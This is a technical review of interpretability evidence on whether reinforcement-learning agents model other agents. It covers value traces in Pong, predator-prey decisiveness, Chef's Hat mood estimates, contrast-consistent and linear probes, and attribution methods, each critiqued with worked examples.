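This explanation fits the rises better than the drops. The Q-learning update takes the maximum over the agent's own next actions, so in the ideal case an agent's value leaves out its own later random moves. It still includes the opponent's random moves, because an independent learner treats them as part of the environment. Each network was therefore estimating, roughly, how well its agent would do without random moves of its own against an opponent that still made them, which may also account for some of the optimism.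 The rises would then reflect the opponent's behaviour, but only its random moves, which have no goal or plan behind them for a model to capture.

Discounting produces part of the same shape. Suppose that the opponent misses 20% of shots, that a successful return leaves the rally even, and that γ is 0.99 per step. Thirty steps before the ball reaches the opponent, the value is 0.2 × 0.99³⁰, or about 0.15. When the ball arrives, the value is 0.20. It has risen by about a third, although the chance of a miss has not changed. Similarly, the value falls as the ball approaches the agent, because a possible penalty is getting closer.

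Other studies of Pong give the rival reading some support. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) used saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, on an agent that beat the game's built-in player over 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the agent's output depended on little besides its own paddle. After it had played an unreturnable shot, the output depended almost entirely on the ball. The paper's explanation is that the agent didn't need to track the ball and the opponent closely because they moved deterministically, and that after the shot neither paddle could change the outcome. So a network can respond to a won point without using the opponent's position. This doesn't show that the network makes no forecast of the opponent, since an opponent whose movements follow from the ball's can be predicted from the ball alone.

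Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues later found nearly the reverse in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). Deep agents can learn to place their own paddle by the opponent's, which is a good guide to the ball's height because the built-in opponent constantly follows the ball. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, a high-scoring agent failed even to catch the ball. Maps of which parts of the screen mattered to the agent had suggested sensible reasons for its actions, but it relied heavily on the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Someone who moved that paddle and saw the agent respond could have wrongly concluded that it was anticipating the opponent's shots.

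Both studies examined agents trained against a scripted player, and their findings concern what the agents responded to on screen, not value traces. Two learning networks may not follow the ball as closely as the scripted player does, so the shortcut may be less useful to them.

### Recordings that would separate the readings

A trace from ordinary play combines the effects of the ball, both paddles and the time left. To isolate the effect of the right paddle, a researcher could save the game at the moment described in the caption, keep the ball and the left paddle fixed, and record the left network's value with the right paddle at each possible height. If the value hardly changes, it depends on the ball, and the caption is wrong. If the value rises with the distance between the right paddle and the point where the ball will arrive, it depends on whether the opponent can get there.

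The shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues found would produce a different pattern. If the left network uses the right paddle to locate the ball, then moving that paddle should have a similar effect to moving the ball. The network would choose to move its own paddle towards the false ball position, and its value would depend on the distance between them. Recording the preferred action along with the value would show this. Their modified versions of Pong would also help. In one, the opponent is invisible but active, and in the other, it stops moving after returning the ball. The frozen opponent is useful because its paddle can be near the ball's path and still miss, which rarely happens in normal play.

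Separate values for each action would add information to the single curve. If the right player can't reach the ball, nothing the left player does will affect the point, so up, down and stand still should have almost the same value. If a return is likely, the values should differ, because the left player needs to get into position. High values that are nearly equal across actions would fit "the point is won" better than "the rally is going well".

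Replays can then check the number itself. Suppose the researcher restarts the game 200 times from the saved moment and the right player misses 60 times. An estimate that follows this 30% up and down as the right paddle changes position is at least accurate about the opponent. (It would still need a correction for its optimism.)

None of these recordings could show how the network arrives at its values, since a network that simulates the paddle's movement and one that matches the screen to remembered patterns can produce identical traces. The recordings can, however, rule out particular shortcuts. Games against new opponents would be a further check. The journal version by Tampuu and colleagues includes some, but it reports the scores and not the values.

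### A prey's value and the decisiveness of its choices

In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) recorded the critic's value for a prey fleeing from several predators, which come right up beside it, whereas the opponent in Pong stays on the far side of the screen. They wanted to know whether a researcher without access to rewards or values could judge how well an agent is doing from its policy alone. Their candidate measure was decisiveness, meaning how strongly the policy favours particular actions.

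They define it as log|A| − H, where |A| is the number of available actions and H is the entropy of the policy, which measures how spread out its probabilities are. With four actions and logarithms to base 2, an agent that chooses all four equally often scores 0, and one that always makes the same choice scores 2. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an entropy of about 1.36 and a score of about 0.64.

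Another measure compares a predator's policy with the prey's. The researchers put both policies in the predator's position, then both in the prey's, and each time compare the probabilities that the two give to each action. Each comparison gives a score from 0, if the policies are identical, to 1, if they never choose the same action.

Selmonaj and colleagues describe the alignment between the prey's value and its decisiveness over a single episode as reasonable. They give no correlation coefficient, and because they rescaled the curves, only their shapes can be compared, not their heights. The prey's dissimilarity to the predators stayed high throughout, which they take to fit the intuition that prey should act contrary to predators.

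The averages over 500 episodes are more informative than a plain trace, which can't isolate a predator's contribution because all the agents move at once. To obtain the averages, the researchers split each time step and applied the agents' moves one by one in varying order. After each move, they measured the change in value and decisiveness for the agents that had yet to move. The drawback is that the critic has to evaluate half-completed steps that never occur in the game, and the researchers describe these evaluations as hypothetical.

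When a predator moved, the prey tended to become more decisive, but the effect on its value was low. Selmonaj and colleagues interpret this as the prey fleeing more single-mindedly as a predator closes in, and they acknowledge that decisiveness may signal either a good or a bad development. Decisiveness and value measure different things. An agent with two open routes, each worth 0.9, has a high value but no reason to prefer either route, while an agent with one escape worth −0.5 and other moves worth −1 has a low value but a clear preference. The researchers also found that decisiveness and value did not strictly correspond in a simulated football match.

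If the value in the prey's trace falls when only a predator has moved, the critic is sensitive to that predator's position, which is more than the Pong traces establish. But a critic for an agent that dodges rolling boulders would behave the same way, because being close to a boulder also tends to come before a loss. Sensitivity to position is the lowest of the five grades. The trace doesn't show whether the prey expects a predator to cut a corner, or treats a slow predator differently from a fast one in the same place. The critic also takes no part in choosing the prey's moves.

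The dissimilarity score has even less to do with the prey's knowledge, because the researchers calculate it by running the predators' policies, which the prey cannot access. Two agents with opposite rewards will usually behave differently in the same spot even if neither has learned anything about the other's aims. In the 500-episode averages, the prey's own moves also slightly reduced its dissimilarity to the predators, contrary to what the single episode suggested.

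### Judging an opponent by one's own values

The Pong and chase studies recorded how an agent's value changed when another agent acted. *Moody Learners* (Barros, Tanevska and colleagues, 2020) went further and used one agent's Q-values to estimate how its opponents were doing. The agents played Chef's Hat, a card game in which four players start with 17 cards each and race to get rid of them. Some agents learned by deep Q-learning (DQL) and others by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method.

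The procedure starts by converting Q-values into a "confidence" between 0 and 1, which is supposed to express the chance that an action leads to victory. The published formula is:

C = ½ log₁₀( Q(s, a) / R )

R is the largest reward still available, which starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.01 per turn, and the researchers set any result below 0 to 0. The printed formula has a mistake. The logarithm of a ratio below 1 is negative, so the formula gives zero confidence for every Q-value up to R. Adding 1 to the right-hand side would fix this, because a Q-value equal to R would then give full confidence and one a hundredth as large would give none. The plotted confidences are not all zero, so the program presumably used a corrected version like this.

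Confidence varies sharply from move to move, so Barros and colleagues smooth it. They convert each reading to a point on scales of pleasure and arousal, borrowed from psychology, and feed the points to a small network that keeps a changing set of typical recent readings. The average of these is the agent's "mood". Over ten games in a row, of which the DQL agent won three and the PPO agent seven, they found that winning streaks were easy to see in the mood but hard to see in the confidence. This is partly because the procedure sets pleasure to 1 after a win and 0 after a loss, and gives an ordinary action at most 0.5, so the mood already includes the results it is supposed to explain.

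To estimate an opponent's mood, the agent's program needs the opponent's cards, which are hidden, so it fills in the unknown ones at random 100 times. It then applies the agent's own Q-function to each resulting hand and the action the opponent actually took. This is closer to a model of another agent than anything in the Pong study, because the program keeps a separate running estimate for each opponent and updates it with every move.

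The researchers tested the estimates in 100 games between two DQL agents and two PPO agents, by correlating each agent's estimate of an opponent with that opponent's own reading:

| Pairing | Confidence | Mood |
|---|---|---|
| Same learning method | 0.77 to 0.86 | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| Different methods | 0.04 to 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.24 |

The estimates worked only for opponents that had learned in the same way. The DQL agents had learned to be confident towards the end of a match and the PPO agents towards the beginning, so each judged the other by the wrong standard. The two kinds of value may also not be comparable, since PPO doesn't ordinarily learn action values. Hidden cards can't be the main obstacle, because the program guessed them for both kinds of opponent.

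Barros and colleagues see a general trend even in the correlations between different methods, but it is very weak, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation. The high correlations may also be misleading, because two agents whose confidence always rises late in a match will produce similar curves even if neither's estimate is related to the other's cards. Correlating the readings at the same stage of many matches would show how much correlation remains after controlling for the stage of the game.

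The procedure estimates how good a move would look to the ego agent if it were in the opponent's position. That can be a sensible first guess about an unfamiliar opponent, but it fails when the opponent judges moves by different standards, which is when a separate model would be most valuable. The agents also did not use the estimates when choosing their cards; the researchers leave that for future work. Under the definition of a model that requires such use, these agents had no models of each other, although the researchers had built something that could become one.

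### Correlation with an opponent, and moments worth testing

In competitive Pong, a player gains reward only when its opponent misses, so any roughly accurate value function must rise when a miss is likely, however the network computes it. Observing this correlation is a useful check on training but only weak evidence that the network models its opponent. If a researcher believes that a network would show the correlation 95% of the time with an opponent model and 90% of the time without one, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of a model by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The ball's path also affects both the value estimate and the opponent's next action, so the two would be correlated even if the network ignored the opponent.

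Traces are much better at finding the few moments, among thousands of frames, that deserve a controlled test. For this the change in value is more helpful than its height, once the researcher has allowed for reward and discounting:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the state-value counterpart of the error that Q-learning uses to correct its estimates. If the values are accurate, δ averages zero in every state. In the example of the opponent who misses 20% of shots, the value rises from 0.15 to 0.20 while the ball is in flight, but δ stays at zero because the rise comes entirely from discounting. When the outcome is settled, δ is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 after a miss and −0.20 after a return. The Pong networks' constant overestimate also has little effect on δ, since an excess of 0.5 in every state changes it by only 0.005 per step.

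A large δ is expected when a player misses the ball, but an earlier one is more interesting. Suppose the left player's value jumps while the ball is in flight, just as the right paddle hesitates. The researcher can edit that frame to remove the hesitation, leaving the ball and the left paddle unchanged. If the jump remains, something else on the screen caused it. If it disappears, the network was responding to the opponent's movement, and the researcher can examine its activations at that frame to look for what it had encoded.

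## Finding value estimates inside a network

The policy network of an actor-critic agent outputs no value, so a researcher who wants to log a value trace for it has to search its activations for an estimate of expected return.

A policy network may not contain a value estimate, because choosing an action only requires knowing which action is better. A Pong policy could move up whenever the ball is above its paddle and play well without estimating who will win the point. Once the ball is out of reach, the value is close to −1 but every action is equally useless, so the policy gains nothing from representing that value. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues searched for a value estimate in Pong agents trained with PPO. They reasoned that a policy network probably needs some internal representation of value to output an action. They also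 saw finding one as a first step towards finding planning, since a policy that plans by comparing possible futures would have to evaluate them.

The standard tool is a supervised linear probe. The researcher records a network's activations in many situations, labels each situation with a value, and fits a weighted sum of the activations to the labels. But the labels come from outside the policy. If the activations contain the positions of the ball and paddles, a weighted sum of them may predict the value well even if the policy never combines them that way. Dumas and colleagues therefore also tried a method that needs no labels.

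### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) to find out which statements a language model represents as true. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. They trained a probe on these activations to give each statement a probability of being true. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the training loss penalised probabilities that didn't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this by always giving both statements a probability of 0.5, so another term penalised probabilities near 0.5.

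Hänni, who also worked on the Pong project, generalised the idea in *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*. A researcher writes down the relations that a concept must satisfy and searches the network for something that satisfies them. For example, in a two-player zero-sum game such as competitive Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the two players' values should add up to zero.

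Dumas and colleagues let two agents play each other and recorded both players' views at every time step. The views s and s′ of the same moment form a pair. The researchers passed both through the network, took the activations at a chosen layer, and trained a probe f to give outputs between −1 and 1 with this loss:

L = (f(s) + f(s′))² + α [ (1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)² ]

The part before α is the consistency term, which is zero when the two outputs are exact opposites. The part in square brackets is the informative term, which rules out the trivial answer of 0 for every view. With outputs of 0.6 and −0.5, the consistency term is 0.01 and the informative term is 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41.

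The informative term creates a problem of its own. Suppose the ball is in the right half of the screen and the left player has a slight advantage, worth 0.2. Three probes would score as follows:

| Probe | Left player's view | Right player's view | Consistency term | Informative term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| True value | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Side of the ball | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

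The side-of-the-ball probe outputs 1 when the ball is in the other player's half and −1 when it is in the player's own half. It has a lower loss than the true value. Changing α can't reverse this ranking, because all three probes have a consistency term of zero and α only scales the informative term. A probe might reduce its loss by stretching small values towards 1 and −1, but it would then mainly indicate which player is ahead. In the traces that Tampuu and colleagues recorded, the value rose and fell with the direction of the ball, so a stretched value would be hard to distinguish from the ball's direction.

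### Results in Pong

The agents first trained by playing against themselves, then against a random mixture of themselves and fixed earlier versions. Dumas and colleagues mostly studied the most capable agent that had separate policy and value networks. Separate networks make the test cleaner because training the critic can put value information into shared layers even if the policy never uses it.

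In the critic, CCS found value-like directions in late layers with certain informative losses. This is mainly a check that the method can work, because a critic normally computes its output as a weighted sum of its final-layer activations, so that layer must contain a value direction. In early layers and in the policy network, the probe instead picked up more prominent features, namely which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Changing α didn't help much, as expected from the table.

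One commenter on the project expected a policy network to represent value in its middle layers, not its last one. The researchers replied that they had probed the middle layers too, and that the two ball features were "really salient" there.

Supervised probes did find a representation of value in the policy network, but their labels were the critic's outputs. The critic predicted mostly even values until the ball had passed a player, so a probe could match many of the labels just by detecting whether the ball had passed. Dumas and colleagues describe the work as an initial exploration and did not measure how closely any probe matched the critic's values or the actual returns. The evidence that the policy network represents value is therefore weak, but the failure of CCS doesn't rule out such a representation.

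Removing the distracting features first might help. In language models, researchers normalise the "yes" and "no" statements separately so that the probe can't simply detect the final word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent feature may not be the model's knowledge either. In Pong, subtracting the average activations for each player's view removes only what stays constant in that view, but the ball changes sides throughout a rally. A researcher could subtract a separate average for each side and direction of the ball, but this would also remove part of the value signal, since the value depends on both. Dumas and colleagues tried a form of normalisation but never tested it thoroughly. They expect that identifying all the distracting features without supervision may be difficult in more complex games.

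A better test of any probe that appears to work, also suggested in the comments, is to create artificial positions in which the paddle misses the ball by increasing amounts. If the probe tracks value, its output should fall as a miss becomes more certain, but it should stay the same if the probe tracks which side the ball is on.

Even a probe direction that satisfies the opponent-symmetry constraint is not in itself evidence that the agent represents its opponent's value. During play, the agent receives only its own view s. The researcher supplies the opponent's view s′ and runs the network again. The relation between the two outputs comes from the game's payoffs, and which side the ball is on satisfies it perfectly. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's value is also the agent's own value with the sign reversed, so the same direction encodes both.

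Separating the two players' values requires a game in which one value can change without an opposite change in the other, but the relation that the loss relies on does not hold in such a game. In cooperative Pong, for example, the players' values are equal, so the consistency term would have to reward equal outputs. A probe for the speed of the ball would also satisfy that term.

### Replacing the opponent with rewards

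A commenter asked whether the search could work in single-player or non-zero-sum games. The researchers replied with notes by project member Klassert, which propose getting the relation the search needs from the agent's own future. Under this proposal, a researcher would make several noisy copies of a nearly optimal policy, record the activations and rewards as each copy plays, and then train a linear probe to reduce δ². Here δ is the same error used to pick out moments worth testing in a value trace, but computed from the probe's values.

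Alternatively, the probe can learn to predict the return that followed each state. If rewards are rare, a probe that always outputs 0 would fit most of the data, so the proposal includes a loss term that favours varied outputs. Another term, which needs no rewards, uses extra probes to estimate the values of the noisy copies and penalises the probes when a copy's estimated value exceeds the original policy's. The researcher checks the probe by comparing its values with the returns in new games. In simple environments, the researcher can also plan with the probe's values and compare the resulting behaviour with the policy's.

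A commenter objected that using the true reward in the loss feels like "cheating". This is a good objection because a probe trained on rewards learns to predict what will happen from any useful information in the activations, regardless of what the agent expects. Suppose an agent learned against opponents who missed 90% of its shots and now faces one who misses 20%. A probe trained on rewards from the new games would adjust to the 20%, hiding any error in the agent's expectations that the researcher might want to find. The commenter suggested studying how a feature affects behaviour instead, but saw that it would be hard to separate what happens from what the agent "thought" would happen.

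The reward-free term avoids this objection, but many quantities could satisfy it. In Pong, noise would probably also reduce the expected number of balls the agent returns. Hänni similarly warns about searching for utilities, because the relations that define them also hold for the expectation of any random variable. For instance, the discounted number of times the ball will hit a wall obeys a Bellman equation with wall hits in place of rewards. Researchers can use the Bellman equation to identify value only if they specify which reward to add up.

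### Attribution in CoinRun

Attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a value that the network already outputs. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applied it to an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past buzzsaws, lava and walking enemies to reach a coin at the end of each level. The coin is the only reward, so the value is the discounted probability of reaching it. The network has no memory and computes both the value and the policy from a single image.

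The simplest method multiplies each activation by the value's sensitivity to it, but this can miss a contribution that has levelled off. Suppose an activation raises the value by its own size up to a maximum of 1, and the activation is currently 2. A small change now has no effect, so the method gives it no credit, although the activation has raised the value by 1. Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients, which measure the sensitivity all the way from zero up to the actual activations a. If F is the part of the network that turns these activations into a value, activation i receives:

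aᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αa)/∂aᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 to 1 and scales all the activations together. In the example, the sensitivity is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the activation's contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The contributions of all the activations add up to F(a) − F(0), the current value minus the value with every activation in the layer set to zero.

The researchers grouped these contributions into a few recurring features. Coins usually raised the value, while buzzsaws and enemies usually lowered it. One feature detected enemies moving left. Another responded both to enemies moving right and to the agent's own character, so it did not distinguish the agent from those enemies.

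To check the result, Hilton and colleagues edited the network so that later layers no longer received the feature for left-moving enemies. Over 10,000 levels, the share the agent failed by hitting such an enemy rose from 0.16% to 4.69%, while failures due to buzzsaws hardly changed. Few attribution claims get this kind of support. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey et al., 2019) surveys how researchers use saliency maps to explain agents' behaviour. One claim it lists is that a Pong agent had overfitted to its particular opponent, but nobody had tested this by experiment.

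Hilton and colleagues also found that attribution sometimes gave an object's contribution the opposite sign to the one they expected. They suggest this may happen when objects tend to appear together. In their toy example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If the value should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. In the second case, the wall's negative contribution would not mean that walls are dangerous.

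### Dividing the credit between ball and opponent

The same problem is severe in Pong, where Delfosse and colleagues found a correlation of over 99% between the heights of the ball and the scripted opponent's paddle. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) applies a method from game theory that divides credit among features. A feature's Shapley value is how much the output changes when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. To calculate it, the researcher must decide what the network would output when some features are unknown.

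How a researcher fills in unknown features can determine whether the opponent gets any credit. Suppose the ball is equally likely to be high or low, and the opponent's paddle always matches it. A network's value estimate depends only on the ball and is 0.2 when the ball is high and −0.2 when it is low. On a screen where both are high, the researcher could fill in unknown features with what usually accompanies the known ones. A high paddle then implies a high ball, so revealing either feature first raises the expected value from 0 to 0.2. Averaged over both orders, the ball and the paddle each receive a credit of 0.1, although the network never uses the paddle.

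The researcher could instead fill in each unknown feature independently of the others. The ball then gets the full 0.2 and the paddle gets nothing, which matches how this network works. But the calculation includes screens with a high ball and a low paddle, which never occur in the game. A trained network's output on such screens may be unreliable.

Beechey and colleagues also distinguish between explaining an agent's behaviour, the actual outcomes, and its predictions of those outcomes. Some recent work on assigning credit among agents explains outcomes. *MACIE* (2025) calculates each agent's share of a result by comparing what happens when different groups of agents follow their learned policies while the rest follow a baseline. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) masks one agent out of a recorded run and compares the rewards. Both methods can show that an agent mattered to the result even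 if no other agent's value estimate took account of it. Selmonaj and colleagues' predator-prey study is closer to the question here because it measured how the critic's value for one agent changed after another agent moved.

### What an opponent's pixels can show

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) measured how much each object on the screen mattered to Pong agents during training. The agents' outputs depended first on the displayed scores, then on the ball, then on the opponent's paddle, and finally on their own paddle. The researchers took these measurements through a layer that feeds both the actor and the critic, so the results do not isolate the value estimate. They also caution that such measurements alone cannot establish whether the policy uses a feature.

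Other Pong agents seem to use the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues found, locating the ball by the opponent's paddle. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes an agent trained against an opponent that always followed the ball. Against a human, or an opponent that followed the ball only part of the time, this agent did no better than random play. Delfosse and colleagues also removed the opponent from the inputs of their own, more transparent agents, which still learned to win by playing steep shots that are hard to return.

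Even if a researcher rules out this shortcut and shows that the opponent's pixels change the value, the result reaches only the lowest of the five grades, reacting to another agent's position. CoinRun's buzzsaws lower the value just as its enemies do, and a buzzsaw has no policy to model. A network without memory also produces the same value and the same attribution for two opponents who look identical on the screen, even if their policies differ.

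An agent with memory could assign different values to two opponents because of how they behaved earlier. Attribution could then trace the difference to the agent's hidden state, but it would not show whether that state encodes the opponent's speed, its goal or only which familiar opponent it is.

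## Probes for other agents' goals

A linear probe can help to separate these possibilities, because the researcher chooses what it has to predict. To look for goals instead of values, the researcher labels each recording of the agent's activations with the goal that the other agent turned out to have in that episode. If h is the list of recorded activations, the probe gives each possible goal k a score:

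sₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

The list wₖ holds one weight per activation, and bₖ is a constant. The probe predicts the goal with the highest score. Training changes only these weights and constants, not the agent's network. The researcher then tests the probe on new episodes and compares its accuracy with guessing, which is right 33% of the time for three equally common goals.

A more powerful probe might detect more information, but it might also compute the other agent's goal on its own. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the network's activations. If it succeeds, the network holds the information in a form that its later layers could easily use, since they also start by taking weighted sums.

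Like a linear probe, a network's value output is usually a weighted sum of activations, but training fixes its weights. Suppose three agents have to cover three landmarks, and the ego agent is heading for the third. If its partners are equally well placed, the team's return is the same whichever of them takes the first landmark, so an accurate value can't be used to tell which partner is going to which landmark. The activations may still differ between the two cases, and a probe with other weights could tell them apart.

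### Three agents and three landmarks

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), Matiisen, Labash and colleagues probed agents trained on this task. A longer journal version (2022) changed parts of the method and qualified some of the conclusions.

The agents and landmarks start at random positions on a flat surface, and each episode lasts 25 steps. The reward falls as the landmarks get further from their nearest agents, and each collision lowers it further, so the team does best when each agent covers a different landmark. Matiisen and colleagues trained the agents with MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic method with centralised critics. They probed only the policy networks, which map each agent's own observation to an action.

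That observation consists of 14 numbers: the agent's own velocity and position, and the positions of the landmarks and the other two agents relative to itself. It doesn't include the partners' velocities, and the network has no memory, so it can't work out from earlier positions which way they are moving.

The policy network has two hidden layers of 128 units each. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers froze the networks and recorded 4,000 more episodes. They then trained probes to predict the landmark that each agent would cover at the end, using a separate probe for each time step. Each probe's input was the observation, layer 1, layer 2 or the action.

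Agents trained with standard MADDPG were unsuitable for this test because they had favourite landmarks. In one training run, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes that ended with exactly one agent at each landmark. A probe for agent 3 could therefore score 99% by always answering "landmark 3", without using the activations. In that run, always guessing each agent's favourite would be right about 83% of the time on average.

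To remove this imbalance, Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the order of the agents in every episode. In the standard version, each partner's position always occupies the same place in the observation, so a network can learn that the partner listed last goes to landmark 3. Shuffling makes such fixed assumptions useless. The main results come from the shuffled agents:

| | Preprint | Journal version |
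|---|---|---|
| Test method | A random quarter of episodes held out | Four-fold cross-validation |
| Episodes used | All 4,000 | Those in which each other agent covered just one landmark |
| Accuracy for partners, layer 1 | 50–70% | 55–80% |
| Accuracy for partners, actions | At chance | Close to chance |

Dropping the episodes without a clear final landmark may explain part of the improvement. In both versions, probes predicted partners' landmarks better from layer 1 than from the raw observations or layer 2. They were usually best at predicting the agent's own landmark. Accuracy rose during the episode but was above chance even at the first step, before anyone had moved. The journal version suggests that this early accuracy may come from assuming that each agent goes to its closest landmark.

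The drop from layer 1 to layer 2 is not surprising. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) found that the classes a network was trained to output became easier to separate with every layer, but a partner's landmark is not an output here. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that layer 2 focuses on the agent's own next action and loses some of the information about its partners.

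### Why layer 1 beats the raw observation

Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents learned a transformation that makes their partners' intentions more explicit. The observation already contains everything that layer 1 could know, so the gain is one of form. A simplified version of the task, with two landmarks on a line, shows what has to change:

| Landmark A | Landmark B | Partner | Closest landmark |
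|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | A |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | B |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | B |

No weighted sum of the three positions can separate the A cases from the B cases. In each column, the positions in the first two rows add up to 2, and so do those in the last two rows. Any weighted sum therefore gives the two A cases the same combined total as the two B cases, so it can't put both A cases above a threshold and both B cases below it.

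One hidden layer is enough to solve the problem. Each unit outputs its input if that input is positive and 0 otherwise, so two units can compute the distance between the partner and landmark A, and two more can compute the distance to landmark B. A linear probe then only has to subtract one distance from the other. Any network that compares positions, even if only to steer its own agent, should therefore yield poor probe accuracy from raw observations and better accuracy from layer 1.

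The journal version also tested the accuracies against chance (33%) and found that most were highly significant. This test is easy to pass, because if it used all 4,000 episodes, an accuracy of 35% would be more than two standard errors above chance.

### What the agent's own landmark gives away

A probe can predict a partner's landmark better than chance even if the ego agent's network encodes only its own landmark. Suppose that the three agents always cover three different landmarks. If the ego agent is going to landmark 3, a given partner must be going to 1 or 2, so a probe that rules out landmark 3 and guesses between the others is right 50% of the time, 17 percentage points above chance. This arithmetic is not from either version of the study.

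If the probe reads the agent's own landmark correctly with probability q, it still guesses the partner's landmark correctly half the time in those cases. When it misreads the agent's own landmark, it rules out one of the partners' landmarks by mistake. It is then right a quarter of the time, assuming that errors and partners are spread evenly. The expected accuracy is:

q/2 + (1 − q)/4 = (1 + q)/4

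This gives 50% for a perfect reading, 45% for q = 0.8 and 33% when q is at chance. The shortcut would also be less accurate if two agents occasionally ended up at the same landmark. The preprint's lowest layer 1 accuracies are about equal to the shortcut's 50% maximum, and the journal version's lowest is slightly above it. The shortcut alone can't explain accuracies of 70% or 80%.

Distances to the landmarks can help a probe predict where a partner will go. Suppose a partner ends at its closest landmark in 60% of episodes and at its second closest in 25%. A probe could guess the closest landmark, or the second closest if the ego agent is going to the closest. It would be right in all of the 60%, and in the part of the 25% where the ego agent had taken the closest landmark. If that part is half of the 25%, the probe's accuracy is 72.5%, and if it is four-fifths, the accuracy is 80%. These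 proportions are invented, but they show that the layout and the ego agent's own choice could account for the highest accuracies in either version.

In this task, the network has hardly any other source of information about its partners' goals, because it receives no history of their movements. The rise in accuracy over an episode fits this explanation, because partners get closer to their final landmarks. At best, layer 1 contains a forecast of what agents in that position usually do, which is the second of the five grades. It can't contain a separate estimate of a partner's goal based on that partner's past behavior.

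The network may not contain a full forecast of where each partner will go. Probes on layer 1 were still wrong at least 20% of the time at the last step, when the observation includes the partners' final positions. The journal version suggests this is because an agent only needs to know whether its intended landmark will be free, not which partner will take each landmark.

### Partners that always go to the same place

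Matiisen and colleagues also tested how agents behaved with two new partners, each of which went straight to a fixed landmark. They called these partners "Sheldon" agents, after a television character who insists on his own spot on the couch. Only one landmark remained for the trained agent. The table shows the results for the standard MADDPG agents from the run described above, in which all three landmarks were covered in 48% of episodes with the original partners:

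| Agent | Landmark | Share of choices with original partners | Success when only this landmark was free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 74% | 65% |
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 28% |
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 3 | 99% | 78% |

An agent did better with fixed partners than with its original ones when the fixed partners left its favourite landmark free, because they were more reliable. When the free landmark was one that the agent almost never chose, its success rate fell to between 2% and 5%. The agents could have succeeded without predicting anything, because their partners went directly to the other two landmarks and every observation included the partners' positions. The failure suggests that each agent chose its destination mostly out of habit, and that its partners' positions did little to change that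 choice.

When choosing where to go, the agents made little use of any information about their partners' destinations that a probe could find in these networks. Under the definition that counts such information as a model only if the agent uses it, the probe results alone would overstate what the agents had learned.

This conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to the shuffled agents, which produced the main probe results. Over five training runs, their success rate was 43% with familiar partners and 40% with fixed ones, while the standard agents' rate fell from 55% to 31%. Shuffling seems to have made the agents more responsive to the partners they actually had. Training each agent with an ensemble of different policies didn't help in the same way, and the success rate fell from 61% to 30%.

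The small drop for the shuffled agents makes them look somewhat better than they are, because the fixed partners never fail. If three agents each do their part independently with probability 0.75, all three succeed about 42% of the time. With two perfect partners, the same agent should succeed 75% of the time, but the shuffled agents succeeded only 40% of the time. This is a rough estimate because the agents' failures aren't independent, but it suggests that shuffled agents still had trouble adapting to unfamiliar partners.

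The claim that the agents "model intentions" is therefore stronger than the evidence. The probes can decode a partner's likely destination from layer 1, and the shuffled agents' behaviour is consistent with their using such information. But an agent that goes to the nearest landmark with no other agent close to it could produce both results.

### Controls for a probe

A probe on the raw observations is more informative if it isn't restricted to weighted sums. A small neural network trained on the observations could compare distances and would show roughly how well the layout predicts a partner's landmark. Layer 1 can't contain more information about that landmark than the observations do. If a linear probe on layer 1 predicted the landmark equally well, the agent's network would hold a nearly complete forecast that a weighted sum can read out. If the linear probe did much worse, the network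 would more likely hold something coarser, such as which landmarks are taken.

Running the same probe on an untrained network tests whether the result depends on learning. A layer of 128 random units also transforms its inputs nonlinearly, and a probe may be able to combine the units' outputs into a rough comparison of distances. Neither version of the landmark study reports this control. In language research, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) found that probes could identify parts of speech about as accurately from a random representation as from one layer of ELMo, a trained language model.

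Their solution was to give each word a random label and measure how well a second probe could learn these labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. Selectivity was much higher for ELMo than for the random representation, although accuracy on the real labels was similar. Linear probes were also more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy.

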